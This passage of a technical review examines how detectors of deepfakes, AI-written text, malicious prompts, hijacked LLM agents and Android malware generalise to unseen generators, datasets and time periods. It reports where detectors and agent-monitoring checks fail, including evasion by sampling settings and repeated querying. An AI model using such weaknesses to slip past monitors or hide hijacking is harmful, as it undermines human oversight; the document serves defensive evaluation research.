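Forensics Adapter was 14 points ahead of Xception on the old fakes and 4 points behind it on the new ones. ProDet also lost its lead. This is the expected effect if the field has adapted to Celeb-DF, though some recent detectors show it less strongly. Effort, which is built on CLIP, scored highest of all 24 detectors on the expanded set.

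In Li and colleagues' results for individual methods, detectors trained on FaceForensics++ do about equally well on face swaps, reenactment and talking faces, although the paper's text states that they do better on swaps. The average frame-level AUC over the 24 detectors is 68.9% for swaps, 69.6% for reenactment and 69.8% for talking faces. The methods within each group differ far more, from 56.7% to 76.7% for swaps and from 57.8% to 81.5% for talking faces. FaceForensics++ contains no talking-face fakes, yet the detectors scored higher on some of them than on any of the swaps.

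This seems to conflict with DF40, where detectors did worse on a new type of fake. One difference is that each DF40 detector trained on a single type, while FaceForensics++ contains both swaps and reenactment. A detector trained on both may depend less on the quirks of either. Li and colleagues' scores were also low throughout, because every test changed the collection too, so a new type of fake had less room to lower them further.

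Li and colleagues also retrained eight of the detectors on the original Celeb-DF, which exposed them to the celebrities and filming conditions but to only one swap method. On the other 21 methods, these detectors averaged 71.7% per frame, the same as when they were trained on FaceForensics++. The paper describes a notable loss from the change of dataset, but these averages show none. Training on the same celebrities and filming conditions may have helped about as much as training on the greater variety of fakes in FaceForensics++.

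### Changing one generator at a time

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a generator is to leave it out of training and keep everything else. Xiong, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *TalkingHeadBench*, did this with six programs that animate a portrait to match a recording or another person's movements. They tested seven detectors under three conditions: known generators with new identities, a new generator, and a new generator with new identities. Their strongest detector, TALL, hardly noticed the change on most generators. On one called EMOPortraits it did much worse:

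| Test on EMOPortraits | AUC | Fakes caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known generator, new identities | 1.00 | 98% |
| New generator | 0.97 | 70% |
| New generator and new identities | 0.97 | 48% |

At a threshold strict enough for practical use, the detector misses half the fakes, even though its AUC is still 0.97. AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag a third of real videos, and the loss here was at the strict thresholds. When EMOPortraits was in its training data, TALL caught 188 of that generator's fakes with high confidence. It missed 72 of those same videos when the generator was left out of training. For LivePortrait, the same change made it miss 5 of 168.

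Xiong and colleagues deliberately made the test harder by removing about 63% of the videos they generated, first those with visible faults and then any that four existing detectors all flagged with at least 90% confidence.

In *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran an even more tightly controlled comparison, using scientific figures. They had two image generators, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-image-1.5, recreate figures from published papers using prompts derived from the same sources. They saved all images in the same format, matched each fake's size to its original, and kept figures from one paper on the same side of the split. The subject matter and the real figures therefore stay fixed while the generator changes. The table gives the percentage of each kind of figure that two detectors classified correctly.

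| Detector and the fakes it trained on | Real figures | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-image-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, Nano Banana Pro | 99.72 | 97.57 | 28.40 |
| Effort, GPT-image-1.5 | 99.92 | 51.95 | 98.99 |
| Effort, both | 98.30 | 92.63 | 95.81 |
| NPR, Nano Banana Pro | 65.80 | 98.93 | 87.69 |
| NPR, GPT-image-1.5 | 81.41 | 51.21 | 96.96 |

The score of Effort, the best of the 24 detectors on Celeb-DF++, fell from 97.57% to 28.40% when the generator changed. NPR, which looks at relationships between neighbouring pixels, seems to transfer much better in one direction, catching 87.69% of the other generator's fakes, but it labelled about a third of the real figures as fake. Korshunov and Marcel criticise papers that report accuracy on deepfakes but neglect real videos.

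Hu and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5 and did not report how well the detectors ranked figures from the unseen generator. A different threshold might therefore recover part of Effort's loss, but choosing one would require examples from the new generator.

Transfer also depended on direction. On average, nine detectors scored 48.7% on GPT-image-1.5's figures after training on Nano Banana Pro's, but only 26.1% in the reverse direction. A single similarity score for the two generators couldn't predict both results. The easier direction also varies with the detector, as Effort showed the opposite pattern.

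### Why a similar architecture predicts transfer poorly

TalkingHeadBench only partly supports the idea, suggested by Wang and colleagues' results, that detectors transfer between generators built from similar parts. When Xiong and colleagues held out one of the two AniPortrait variants and kept the other in the training data, TALL still detected at least 99% of the fakes. They also held out Hallo2 while keeping Hallo, a diffusion model that animates a portrait from audio, in the training data. Hallo2 works from the same inputs, but TALL's detection rate on it fell from 99% to 89%, and the AUC of HiFi-Net, another of the seven detectors, fell from 0.92 to 0.48.

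Gushchin and colleagues wrote a prompt for each real photo in their collection and gave it to several generators, so that real and fake images would show similar things. They then fine-tuned published detectors on part of the collection and tested them on images from generators both in and outside the training data. Playground v2.5 was not in the training data, but its images were among the easiest to detect, easier than those from several generators the detectors had trained on.

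Many current image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which the decoder of an autoencoder then turns into pixels. Generators with the same decoder can differ in how easily they are detected, even though the decoder runs last and could leave the same traces in their images. Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo both use the autoencoder from FLUX, another family of image generators, but detectors had more trouble with both than with FLUX.1-dev. Faster versions of a generator, which produce an image in fewer steps, are not consistently easier or harder to detect. The fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was easier to detect than the original, while the fast Z-Image-Turbo was hard to detect.

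Gushchin and colleagues point out that these comparisons do not isolate architecture, because the generators also differ in their training and in which samples passed the quality filters. These differences may partly explain the results. The traces in an image come from the whole process that produced it, including the training photos, the number of steps, any sharpening, the output size and the file format. Two generators with the same network design can differ in all of these.

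Accuracy also depends on the detector, which learns a boundary between the particular fake and real images it was trained on. It can easily detect images from an unseen generator if they fall on the fake side of that boundary, and it can still miss images from a generator it was trained on. In the scientific-figure tests, a detector called PatchFor was trained on figures from both Nano Banana Pro and GPT-image-1.5, but it detected only 11.58% of Nano Banana Pro's figures, compared with 95.14% of GPT-image-1.5's.

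In the hardest part of the REALIS collection, average AUC varied by about 0.31 across seven open generators, but by only 0.05 across categories of subject matter. Adding thousands of new scenes from the same generators to a benchmark therefore gives little information about transfer to unseen ones. An average over a handful of unseen generators is not very informative either, since replacing one of them could change it substantially.

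Replacing old training data with new doesn't solve the problem, because detectors can then get worse at recognizing older fakes. After the detector Effort was fine-tuned on the REALIS images, its AUC on WildFake, an older collection, fell from 0.899 to 0.486. The AUC of another detector, SPAI, fell from 0.730 to 0.301. Some detectors improved on some older collections, but a platform that still receives fakes from old generators could miss more of them if it retrains only on new ones.

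### What a laboratory test leaves out

Most of these experiments test clean files, while images and videos in circulation have usually been compressed, resized or edited. Effort's average accuracy on scientific figures, after training on both generators, fell from 95.6% to 71.6% when Hu and colleagues applied light JPEG compression (quality 95). With strong noise it was 66.7%, the same score a detector would get by calling every figure fake, because the average covers one real and two fake categories. The average per-frame AUC of the eight detectors retrained on Celeb-DF fell from 71.7% to 68.2% under medium video compression and to 63.8% under strong compression.

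Processing can also change how detectors rank. Gushchin and colleagues applied random chains of operations, such as blurring, recompression and colour changes, to the hardest part of their collection. A detector based on CLIP features did worse than another, DMID, on the clean images, but after processing it kept an AUC of about 0.76 while DMID fell to 0.63. Conventional detectors generally flagged more real photos and missed more fakes after processing, so an experiment that reports only the share of fakes caught would not show the increase in false alarms.

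AUC also doesn't measure how well a detector works at a particular threshold. DMID separated real images from those made by one variant of FLUX well, with an AUC of about 0.92, but it caught only 35% of the fakes at its default threshold of 0.5.

Forgers also choose what they release, whereas a test usually draws a generator's output at random or filters it by a rule. Wang and colleagues noted that a forger who needs only one convincing fake can generate many and pick one that passes the detector. If a detector catches 95% of a generator's images and judges each independently, a forger who can query it and makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one past it. The filtering in TalkingHeadBench reproduces some of this selection, but it used four detectors chosen for the benchmark, and a forger could run the one that a platform uses.

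## Transfer experiments with AI-written text and attack prompts

Text is a string of characters with no camera noise or compression history, so detectors can't rely on several of the shortcuts that complicate tests on images and speech. They can use only the wording and layout, which depend on the language model, its settings and the prompt.

### How text detectors depend on the generator

Developers often train detectors by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a model built to read text rather than write it. The detector can learn patterns of wording peculiar to the language model that wrote its training examples, and it can then misclassify a later model's text as human-written if that text lacks those patterns.

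Metric-based detectors need no machine-written training examples. Most of them rest on some form of perplexity, which measures how surprising a passage is to an existing language model. For a passage of *T* words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log P(word *t* | the words before it)).

If the reference model gave every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Language models tend to choose words that other language models also rate as likely, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. Binoculars, a widely used detector of this kind, divides the perplexity by a measure of how unlikely one language model's predictions for the same passage are according to another.

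Perplexity-based detectors still depend on the generator, because both the generator and the reference model affect the perplexity. In the RAID dataset, with GPT-2 XL as the reference model, human text has an average perplexity of 21.2 and text from a Cohere model has 23.7. With LLaMA 7B as the reference, the order is reversed, at 9.1 for human text and 5.7 for Cohere. Text from MPT, an open model, has a higher average perplexity than human text under both reference models.

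### Existing detectors on RAID

In 2024, Dugan and colleagues ran twelve detectors on RAID as released, without training any of them on its text. The table shows three of these detectors on text from four of the eleven language models, with the false positive rate held at 5%. Each figure is the percentage of machine-written texts detected, averaged over books, news, Reddit posts, reviews and Wikipedia articles.

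| Detector | Machine text used in training | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | GPT-2 | 98 | 61 | 33 | 50 |
| RADAR | paraphrased machine text | 60 | 79 | 75 | 51 |
| GPTZero (commercial) | undisclosed | 36 | 99 | 96 | 24 |

RoBERTa-Large detects nearly all text from the generator it was trained on but only a third of GPT-4's. GPTZero shows the opposite pattern and misses most of GPT-2's much cruder text, so how hard a generator is to detect depends on the detector. Dugan and colleagues treat GPTZero's pattern as a clue to its training data.

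RADAR's detection rate also varied by category. It caught at least 97% of ChatGPT's text in four of the five categories but only 0.4% of its reviews. It flagged 5% of human texts, so it was less likely to flag a ChatGPT review than a text written by a person.

Some detectors transferred well. Binoculars was not trained on any of RAID's generators, but it detected over 99% of the text from open chat models at their ordinary settings, whether the model always chose the most likely next word or sampled at random. A detector built on a general property of machine text can therefore work on models its developers never tested, as long as their text has that property.

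### The same model with different settings

A repetition penalty is a setting that lowers the probability of words a model has already used, which makes its output less repetitive. RAID includes text from its open models with and without the penalty, and Dugan and colleagues found that the penalty lowered detectors' accuracy by up to 32 points. The table gives the percentage of text caught from the three open models that developers had not tuned for chat (GPT-2, Mistral 7B and MPT 30B).

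| Detector | Most likely word | Most likely word, with penalty | Random sampling | Random sampling, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 99.9 | 62.3 | 72.4 | 0.6 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 97.8 | 56.1 | 79.7 | 0.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large (GPT-2) | 98.5 | 43.0 | 67.2 | 53.4 |
| Originality (commercial) | 99.9 | 64.1 | 89.0 | 51.2 |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 74.7 | 34.6 | 9.4 | 4.8 |

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, both metric-based, go from near-perfect detection to flagging this text less often than human writing. This is probably because random sampling and the penalty both push a model towards unlikely words, which makes the text more surprising than a person's. The generators stay the same across each row, so a test that held out whole models but kept every model at its default settings would have missed this failure.

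Detectors also catch more machine text when a change makes it resemble their training data. RoBERTa-Large caught 56.7% of RAID's unaltered machine text but 72.9% after a T5-based model had paraphrased it. T5 dates from about the same time as GPT-2 and learned from similar data, and Dugan and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing made the text more like the GPT-2 output the detector was trained on.

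They also warned that RAID would wear out as researchers specialised in the kinds of robustness it covers, even without training on its examples.

### The 2025 shared task

A year later, *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) described a competition that used RAID for a different purpose. The teams received RAID's training texts and were told every generator, subject area, setting and disguise in the test, so only the documents were new. Nine teams submitted 23 detectors over three months.

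The best entry, from the technology company Leidos, detected 99.4% of machine-written text at a 5% false positive rate. An entry from Pangram, which sells a commercial detector, detected 99.3%. Five submissions passed 99%, four of them from Leidos. With disguised text included, each company's best entry detected 97.7%.

The organisers also ran older detectors on the same test. Binoculars caught 79.0% of the AI-written texts, against 79.6% on RAID a year earlier, and RoBERTa-Large caught 55.7%, against 56.7%, so the test had not become easier. The new entries did better mainly because their developers had trained them on RAID's generators. Leidos used a compressed version of RoBERTa, which is a smaller network than RoBERTa-Large, but RoBERTa-Large had been trained on GPT-2 output alone.

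Some detectors performed poorly even though their developers had access to the right training data. One team fine-tuned RoBERTa on RAID and caught 30.8% of AI-written texts. Another team's detector caught 3.2%, less than random flagging would have caught.

In one sense, two teams solved RAID by showing that a single detector can recognise new output from eleven known models across eight subject areas, which was uncertain beforehand. The 2024 results instead measure how well a detector does on models its developers did not prepare for. A leaderboard that listed 99.4% above 79.0% without saying which detectors had trained on RAID would wrongly suggest that two years of research had closed the transfer gap.

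Dugan and Zhu's team state that a detector that succeeds on known generators may still fail on unseen ones. They defend the easier test on practical grounds, arguing that most of the text a detection service receives probably comes from a few popular models, so its operator can reasonably focus on those and neglect the rest. This is a good argument for training on current models, but it gives little support to the 99.4% figure. Their examples of popular models were Gemini Pro, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, none of which is in RAID. Newer versions have since replaced all three, so an operator who follows this strategy has to collect new text and retrain with each important release.

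Quirks in RAID may also have helped the winners. For example, every generated recipe had numbered steps and no human one did. When the organisers removed the most obvious of these differences and retrained a standard RoBERTa model, its score fell from 92.67 to 89.67. They don't yet know how much such cues contributed to the top scores. The organisers also set a separate threshold for each subject area using human texts from that area. A service can do this only if it knows what kind of text it is receiving and has human examples of it.

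### From ChatGPT to Mistral and back

RAID compares existing detectors with different training histories, so it can't show how changing the training data affects a single design. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained the same designs on two collections and tested each trained detector on both. The first, HC3, contains answers from people and ChatGPT. They built the second from questions and human answers on the Reddit forum that also supplied most of HC3's, and had Mistral 7B answer 15,000 of the questions. They matched the human and machine answers to within 20% in length, which removes the most obvious surface cue in HC3. The table gives AUC.

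| Detector | HC3 → HC3 | HC3 → Mistral set | Mistral set → Mistral set | Mistral set → HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.994 | 0.908 |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.953 | 0.889 |
| Small convolutional network | 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| Decision trees on 60 style features | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.997 | 0.904 |
| Random forest on 22 simple features | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.962 | 0.634 |
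| GPT-2 perplexity, no training | 0.910 | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.910 |

The small convolutional network and the decision trees tie with RoBERTa on HC3 but fall far behind it on the Mistral set. The in-benchmark scores are too close to 1 to show which detectors will transfer. The untrained perplexity detector comes last on HC3 but beats four of the six trained detectors on the Mistral set.

Baidya and colleagues describe losses of 5 to 30 points for every kind of detector, but they report losses of only 2.5 and 3.4 points for RoBERTa. The two collections may also be similar despite their different names, because about 69% of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum. Losses could well be larger on news or student essays.

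Here too, AUC understates the loss in performance. RoBERTa trained on HC3 still ranked the Mistral set almost perfectly, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 96.8% to 79.7%. Its average score for a human answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.06 to 0.41, while scores for machine answers stayed close to 1, so nearly all of its new mistakes were human answers labeled as machine-written. The decision trees instead missed machine text, because their average score for a machine answer fell from 0.99 to 0.50 while scores for human answers stayed low. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't tell a user which kind of error to expect.

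Baidya and colleagues then kept HC3's questions and human answers but generated new AI answers with five open models, of 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, that the detectors had not been trained on. RoBERTa's AUC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993. This suggests that changing the generator alone reduces a good detector's performance only slightly when both generators are chat models answering the same questions.

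The paper concludes that a change of subject is the main obstacle, because DeBERTa's scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.61 when the five models answered the other set of questions. But DeBERTa had scored 0.876 on Mistral's answers to questions from that set, so the change of subject can't be the whole explanation.

To test whether similarity between generators predicts these losses, Baidya and colleagues measured the distance between each model's answers and ChatGPT's inside a neural network and compared it with the loss in AUC. Models closer to ChatGPT tended to cause larger losses, the reverse of what the researchers expected. This may be chance, since they tested only five generators and most of the correlations were not significant, but the result doesn't support the idea that similarity guarantees transfer. Transfer isn't guaranteed within a model family either. A simple classifier trained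 on Llama 2's answers had an AUC of 0.992 on other Llama 2 answers and 0.818 on answers from Llama 3.1.

### Tests on the models of 2026

All of these generators are now old. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested detectors on text from 15 recent models, five of them leading commercial ones. The researchers removed a paragraph or mathematical proof from a scientific paper written before ChatGPT, gave a model the rest, and asked it to write the missing passage in the same style. The human and machine versions therefore share a subject and context.

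Huang and colleagues describe Pangram 4, a commercial detector, as the most accurate available. Its developers report that it catches over 99% of machine text in their evaluation, with 0.004% false positives. On text extracted from the scientific papers, it caught 69.4% of the paragraphs by the leading models and 32.4% of the proofs. The developers had excluded mathematical prompts from their evaluation, so their figure did not predict accuracy on this material. Huang and colleagues then chose a new threshold that allowed 0.1% false positives, which raised the detection rates to 87.1% and 65.6%. These figures are rough because the threshold was set on only 3,000 human passages, where 0.1% is three passages. Still, much of Pangram's loss came from a threshold that didn't suit the material.

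Binoculars did far worse. At the same false positive rate, it detected 77% of the text by RAID's chat models but only 0.1% of the leading models' paragraphs, no better than random flagging. Both the generators and the subject had changed, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the drop.

Huang and colleagues also trained their own detectors, leaving four commercial models (GPT-5.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) out of the training data one at a time. Their main detector, SnapJudge, takes an image of the page as input. A small version of it caught 88.0% of the four models' proofs when trained on all 15 generators and 81.2% when the model being tested was left out. The drop was zero for one of the four models and almost 12 points for another.

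A second detector, which read papers' typesetting source code, lost 11 points on proofs, compared with SnapJudge's 7. Huang and colleagues suspect that it had learned how each model tends to mark up formulas. Different markup often produces the same printed page, so a detector given only the page can't learn those patterns.

The new detector, SnapJudge, also worked on older text, although it was trained only on scientific writing. It caught 84% of RAID's chat-model text with 0.1% false positives, and at least 99% of the machine text in three other collections. A large, varied and recent training set can evidently cover a good deal of older text.

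Commercial detectors vary considerably in accuracy on general prose. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) measured the accuracy of seven detectors at a fixed threshold. Pangram reached 0.982, GPTZero 0.909 and Originality 0.897. Originality caught more machine text than some of the others but also flagged more human writing.

A newer approach is to ask a general-purpose language model who wrote a passage. In the HC3 study, GPT-4o-mini had an AUC of 0.85 on HC3 and 0.91 on the Mistral set, well below a trained detector's score on familiar data. Later models do much better. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon classified 98–99% of prose correctly on the document types where they could be compared with Pangram 4.1, which scored 98%. On a fixed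 sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, classified 55% of the prose correctly, GPT-5.2 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 94%.

Language models used as detectors have no fixed benchmark to overfit, but they are still less accurate on some generators than others. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested three generations of language models as detectors of text from three generations. The middle generation of detectors classified about 62% of texts correctly when older models had written the machine-written half and about 58% when the newest models had. Averaged over all detectors, accuracy was 80% for text from Llama 3.3 and 72.8% for text from Claude Opus 4.7. The newest detectors did much better than the older ones throughout, so detectors improved faster than the text became harder to detect.

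### Classifiers of malicious prompts

Security researchers face a similar problem when they build classifiers to flag attacks on language models. Some attack prompts are written to make a model break its rules, and others hide a stranger's instructions in an email or document so that the model follows them instead of its user's. The researchers take their examples from many small public datasets, each made in its own way, so a dataset here is roughly equivalent to a generator in other detection research.

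Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 such datasets totaling 105,000 prompts. The classifiers were probes, simple models that compute a weighted sum of a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. Fomin scored them in two ways. The usual way is to pool all the datasets, train on four fifths of the prompts and test on the rest, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. The stricter way is to train on all but one dataset, test on that one, and repeat this for each dataset.

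| Language model the probe reads | AUC, datasets pooled | AUC, one dataset left out at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four probes have nearly the same pooled scores, but their stricter scores differ by up to nine points. Results on harmless text changed just as much. One harmless dataset consists of ordinary business emails from Enron. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of these emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it did not.

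Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe that recognises one of these datasets can label its prompts correctly. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. A probe could therefore use this shortcut, but that doesn't prove the shortcut causes the gap. Five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt still showed a gap of 12.5 points. Fomin also deleted the 14 features that looked most like shortcuts, and the AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, from reweighting the examples to balancing the classes, changed average performance by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

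Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The stricter AUC pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes, and if one probe's scores run higher than another's, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cautions that its own scores contain such offsets. But offsets can't explain the whole gap, because results for individual datasets vary widely. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of one unseen dataset of hijacking attempts, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model, with the same training data, detected none of it.

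In *Prompted to Discriminate*, AUC for a Llama probe ranged from 0.80 to 0.98 depending on which malicious dataset was left out of the training data. Adding an instruction to classify the prompt raised the two lowest scores to about 0.91 but barely helped a Qwen model.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

Agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail client or a payment service. Some detectors check the record of an agent's tool calls for evidence that it has obeyed a stranger's instructions. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of such detectors and found that six had no test on a second benchmark or source.

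Five detectors were trained on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic records written by one language model, and tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark containing recordings of five commercial models at work. The test used 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 ordinary ones. All five detectors had AUCs between 0.473 and 0.520, with margins of error that included 0.5, the AUC expected from random guessing.

To find out whether the training data or the designs were to blame, Abbasi and colleagues trained the same five designs on AgentDojo itself and tested them on user tasks left out of training.

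| What the detector reads | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo | Conclusion under the study's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten behavioural features, such as the number of calls | 0.482 | 0.741 | weak features |
| The same, plus which tools it called | 0.473 | 0.797 | mixed |
| The sequence of tool calls | 0.513 | 0.840 | failed transfer |
| Numerical summaries of each step's text | 0.481 | 0.956 | failed transfer |
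| All words in the record | 0.520 | 0.996 | failed transfer |

On matched samples, Abbasi and colleagues found gaps of 0.263 to 0.478 between the two scores. Under their rule, a transfer counts as failed only if the control AUC is at least 0.80, the score after transfer is near chance, and the two clearly differ. The behavioural detector's control AUC is far below 0.80, so its low score after transfer is weak evidence about AgentDrift as training data. The second detector falls short by 0.003. They finished writing the rule after they knew the transfer results, which makes it a weaker safeguard, but this matters only for the second detector because its control AUC is so close to the threshold.

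The control's result depends on which part of the data is held out. With the attackers' goals held out instead of the users' tasks, the three detectors that ignore the text fell to between 0.645 and 0.719, while the word-based detector stayed at 0.987.

Five fixed phrases explain that near-perfect score. They occur in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked runs and in none of its ordinary runs, so a rule that looked only for them would have an AUC of 0.998. The phrases also occur in 94.7% of the runs where the attack failed, so the detector has mostly learned to detect whether an attack was attempted, not whether it succeeded. AgentDrift uses a different template for each category of record, so its wording also reveals the category, and the word-based detector scored 0.999 there too. Neither benchmark contains the other's cues.

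The two benchmarks also differ in their tools, their tasks and their definition of a hijack, so the transfer test can't show which difference caused the drop in performance. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift, so Abbasi and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar tools separately. They stayed within AgentDrift and hid a growing share of the tool names from detectors that had trained on all of them. With every name visible, the sequence detector had an AUC of 0.936, and the behavioural detector, which ignores tool names, had 0.830. With every name hidden, the sequence detector fell to 0.674 while the behavioural detector stayed at 0.830. The behavioural detector was already ahead when about half of the names were hidden. Replacing a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training kept the sequence detector's AUC at 0.794 with every name hidden, without lowering it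 when every name was visible.

One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. It was not trained on either benchmark, but Meta had evaluated its instructions on AgentDojo, which may have inflated its scores there. Its AUC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with an open Llama model and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, the Llama version scored 0.856, well below the word-based detector's 0.999, so choosing between them by AgentDrift scores would have favored the detector that fails on AgentDojo. Even with an AUC of 0.930, only about one in ten of the Llama version's alarms on AgentDojo would be correct if 2% of runs were hijacked.

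## Time-ordered tests, mainly of malware detectors

In a time-ordered test, researchers hold out everything newer than a chosen date, rather than a chosen generator or dataset as in the experiments described so far. Malware samples usually carry dates, but collections suitable for these tests are still uncommon. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that most security benchmarks have no usable time axis, and that a single snapshot can't show change over time however researchers split it.

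### How a random split lets in the future

The usual alternative is ten-fold cross-validation, in which researchers shuffle the apps, divide them into ten parts, and test on each part after training on the other nine. As with Drebin's random splits, variants of one family end up in both the training and test sets, and the detector can train on later versions of the programs it is tested on. In real use, it could not train on those later versions or on families that had not yet appeared.

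Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues measured this effect in 2019 with a testing framework called TESSERACT, which Kan and colleagues later extended to 259,230 Android apps from five years. The 2019 study starts from published F1 scores of up to 0.99, which make malware detection look like a solved problem. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of malware caught:

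F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Unlike AUC, it depends on the threshold and on how common malware is in the test. A detector that catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary apps has an F1 of 0.71 on a test with 10% malware and 0.89 on a test with 90%.

### TESSERACT's three rules

Under TESSERACT, every training item must be older than every test item. Within each test period, the malicious and ordinary apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can separate them by age, for example because older malware can't use system functions that Android added later. The test must also contain a realistic share of malware, about 10% for Android, but researchers may vary the share in the training data.

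MaMaDroid, a detector that models how an app's functions call one another, scored 0.99 when its designers cross-validated it on a collection with 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues cross-validated it on 129,728 apps with 10% malware, its F1 was 0.83. Its F1 fell to 0.32 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next two years. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.58 in the same comparison.

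An unrealistically high share of malware can hide this decay completely. With 90% malware in both training and test data, MaMaDroid's F1 in the time-ordered test was 0.96, but flagging every app as malware would have scored 0.95.

Kan and colleagues repeated the comparison on the larger collection with Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. The table gives F1 with 10% malware in both the training and test data.

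| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps both older and newer than the training apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malware and ordinary apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All three rules | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Taking malware and ordinary apps from different periods lowered Drebin's score here but raised it from 0.58 to 0.77 in the 2019 experiments. Such a mismatch can therefore inflate or understate a detector's score, depending on which apps are older.

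### The area under time

A single score for several years mixes good early months with bad later ones. TESSERACT therefore computes F1 separately for each period and summarises the curve with a metric called AUT, the area under time. If *F*ₖ is the score in period *k* and there are *N* periods,

AUT = (1/(*N* − 1)) × Σ (*F*ₖ + *F*ₖ₊₁)/2, with *k* running from 1 to *N* − 1.

Suppose a detector's F1 is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four periods. The averages of neighbouring scores are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and their mean, 0.70, is the AUT. A detector that stayed at 0.70 throughout would have the same AUT, as would one with the same four scores in reverse order, so the curve of F1 over time is still worth looking at.

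After training on 2014 data, Drebin had an AUT of 0.50 over the following 48 months and DeepDrebin 0.49. Drebin's AUT for each of the four years was 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39. Its decline was uneven, with a fall to 0.31 at the start of the third year, a recovery to 0.55 late in the fourth, and a drop to 0.14 in the last three months. For the first two years, the detectors mostly missed more malware while their precision stayed about the same. Precision fell after that.

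The length of the test can also change which detector looks better. In the 2019 study, the neural network seemed to age more slowly than Drebin: its AUT over two years was 0.64, against Drebin's 0.58. On the larger collection, it again scored slightly higher than Drebin over the first two years (0.64 against 0.61) but lower over the next two (0.36 against 0.39).

AUT gives every period the same weight, even one with few apps. Pendlebury and colleagues attributed part of a late drop in their curves to a shortage of apps in the last three months. *EXE-Bench* (2026) tests 30 Windows malware detectors on files collected five years after their training data. It criticises earlier work for giving periods equal weight and proposes a time metric that accounts for the number of samples.

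### What updating a detector recovers

A company would not normally leave a detector unchanged for four years. Kan and colleagues simulated three ways of keeping one useful. The most expensive is to label every new app each month and retrain on all of them. Active learning labels only some apps, here those the detector is least sure about. With rejection, the detector gives no verdict on doubtful apps and quarantines them for a person to inspect.

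| Method | Apps labelled over 48 months | Apps quarantined, Drebin / DeepDrebin | AUT, Drebin | AUT, DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.489 |
| Active learning, 1% a month | 1,993 | 0 | 0.632 | 0.651 |
| Active learning, 10% | 20,127 | 0 | 0.705 | 0.753 |
| Active learning, 25% | 50,355 | 0 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| Retraining on everything | 201,490 | 0 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
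| Rejection | 0 | 29,391 / 35,127 | 0.537 | 0.613 |

Labelling 1% of the apps, about 42 a month, achieved nearly half of the improvement from labelling all of them. Both TESSERACT studies cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 items a day by hand. At that rate, one month's apps in this sample would take about 52 days, so full retraining is mainly useful as an upper limit. Full retraining also fell short of the cross-validation scores of 0.85 and 0.84, even though the training data were never more than about a month out of date.

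The simulation probably used more accurate labels than a company would have in practice. Antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, and the researchers used settled ones. A company that retrained every month on new verdicts would learn from some wrong ones.

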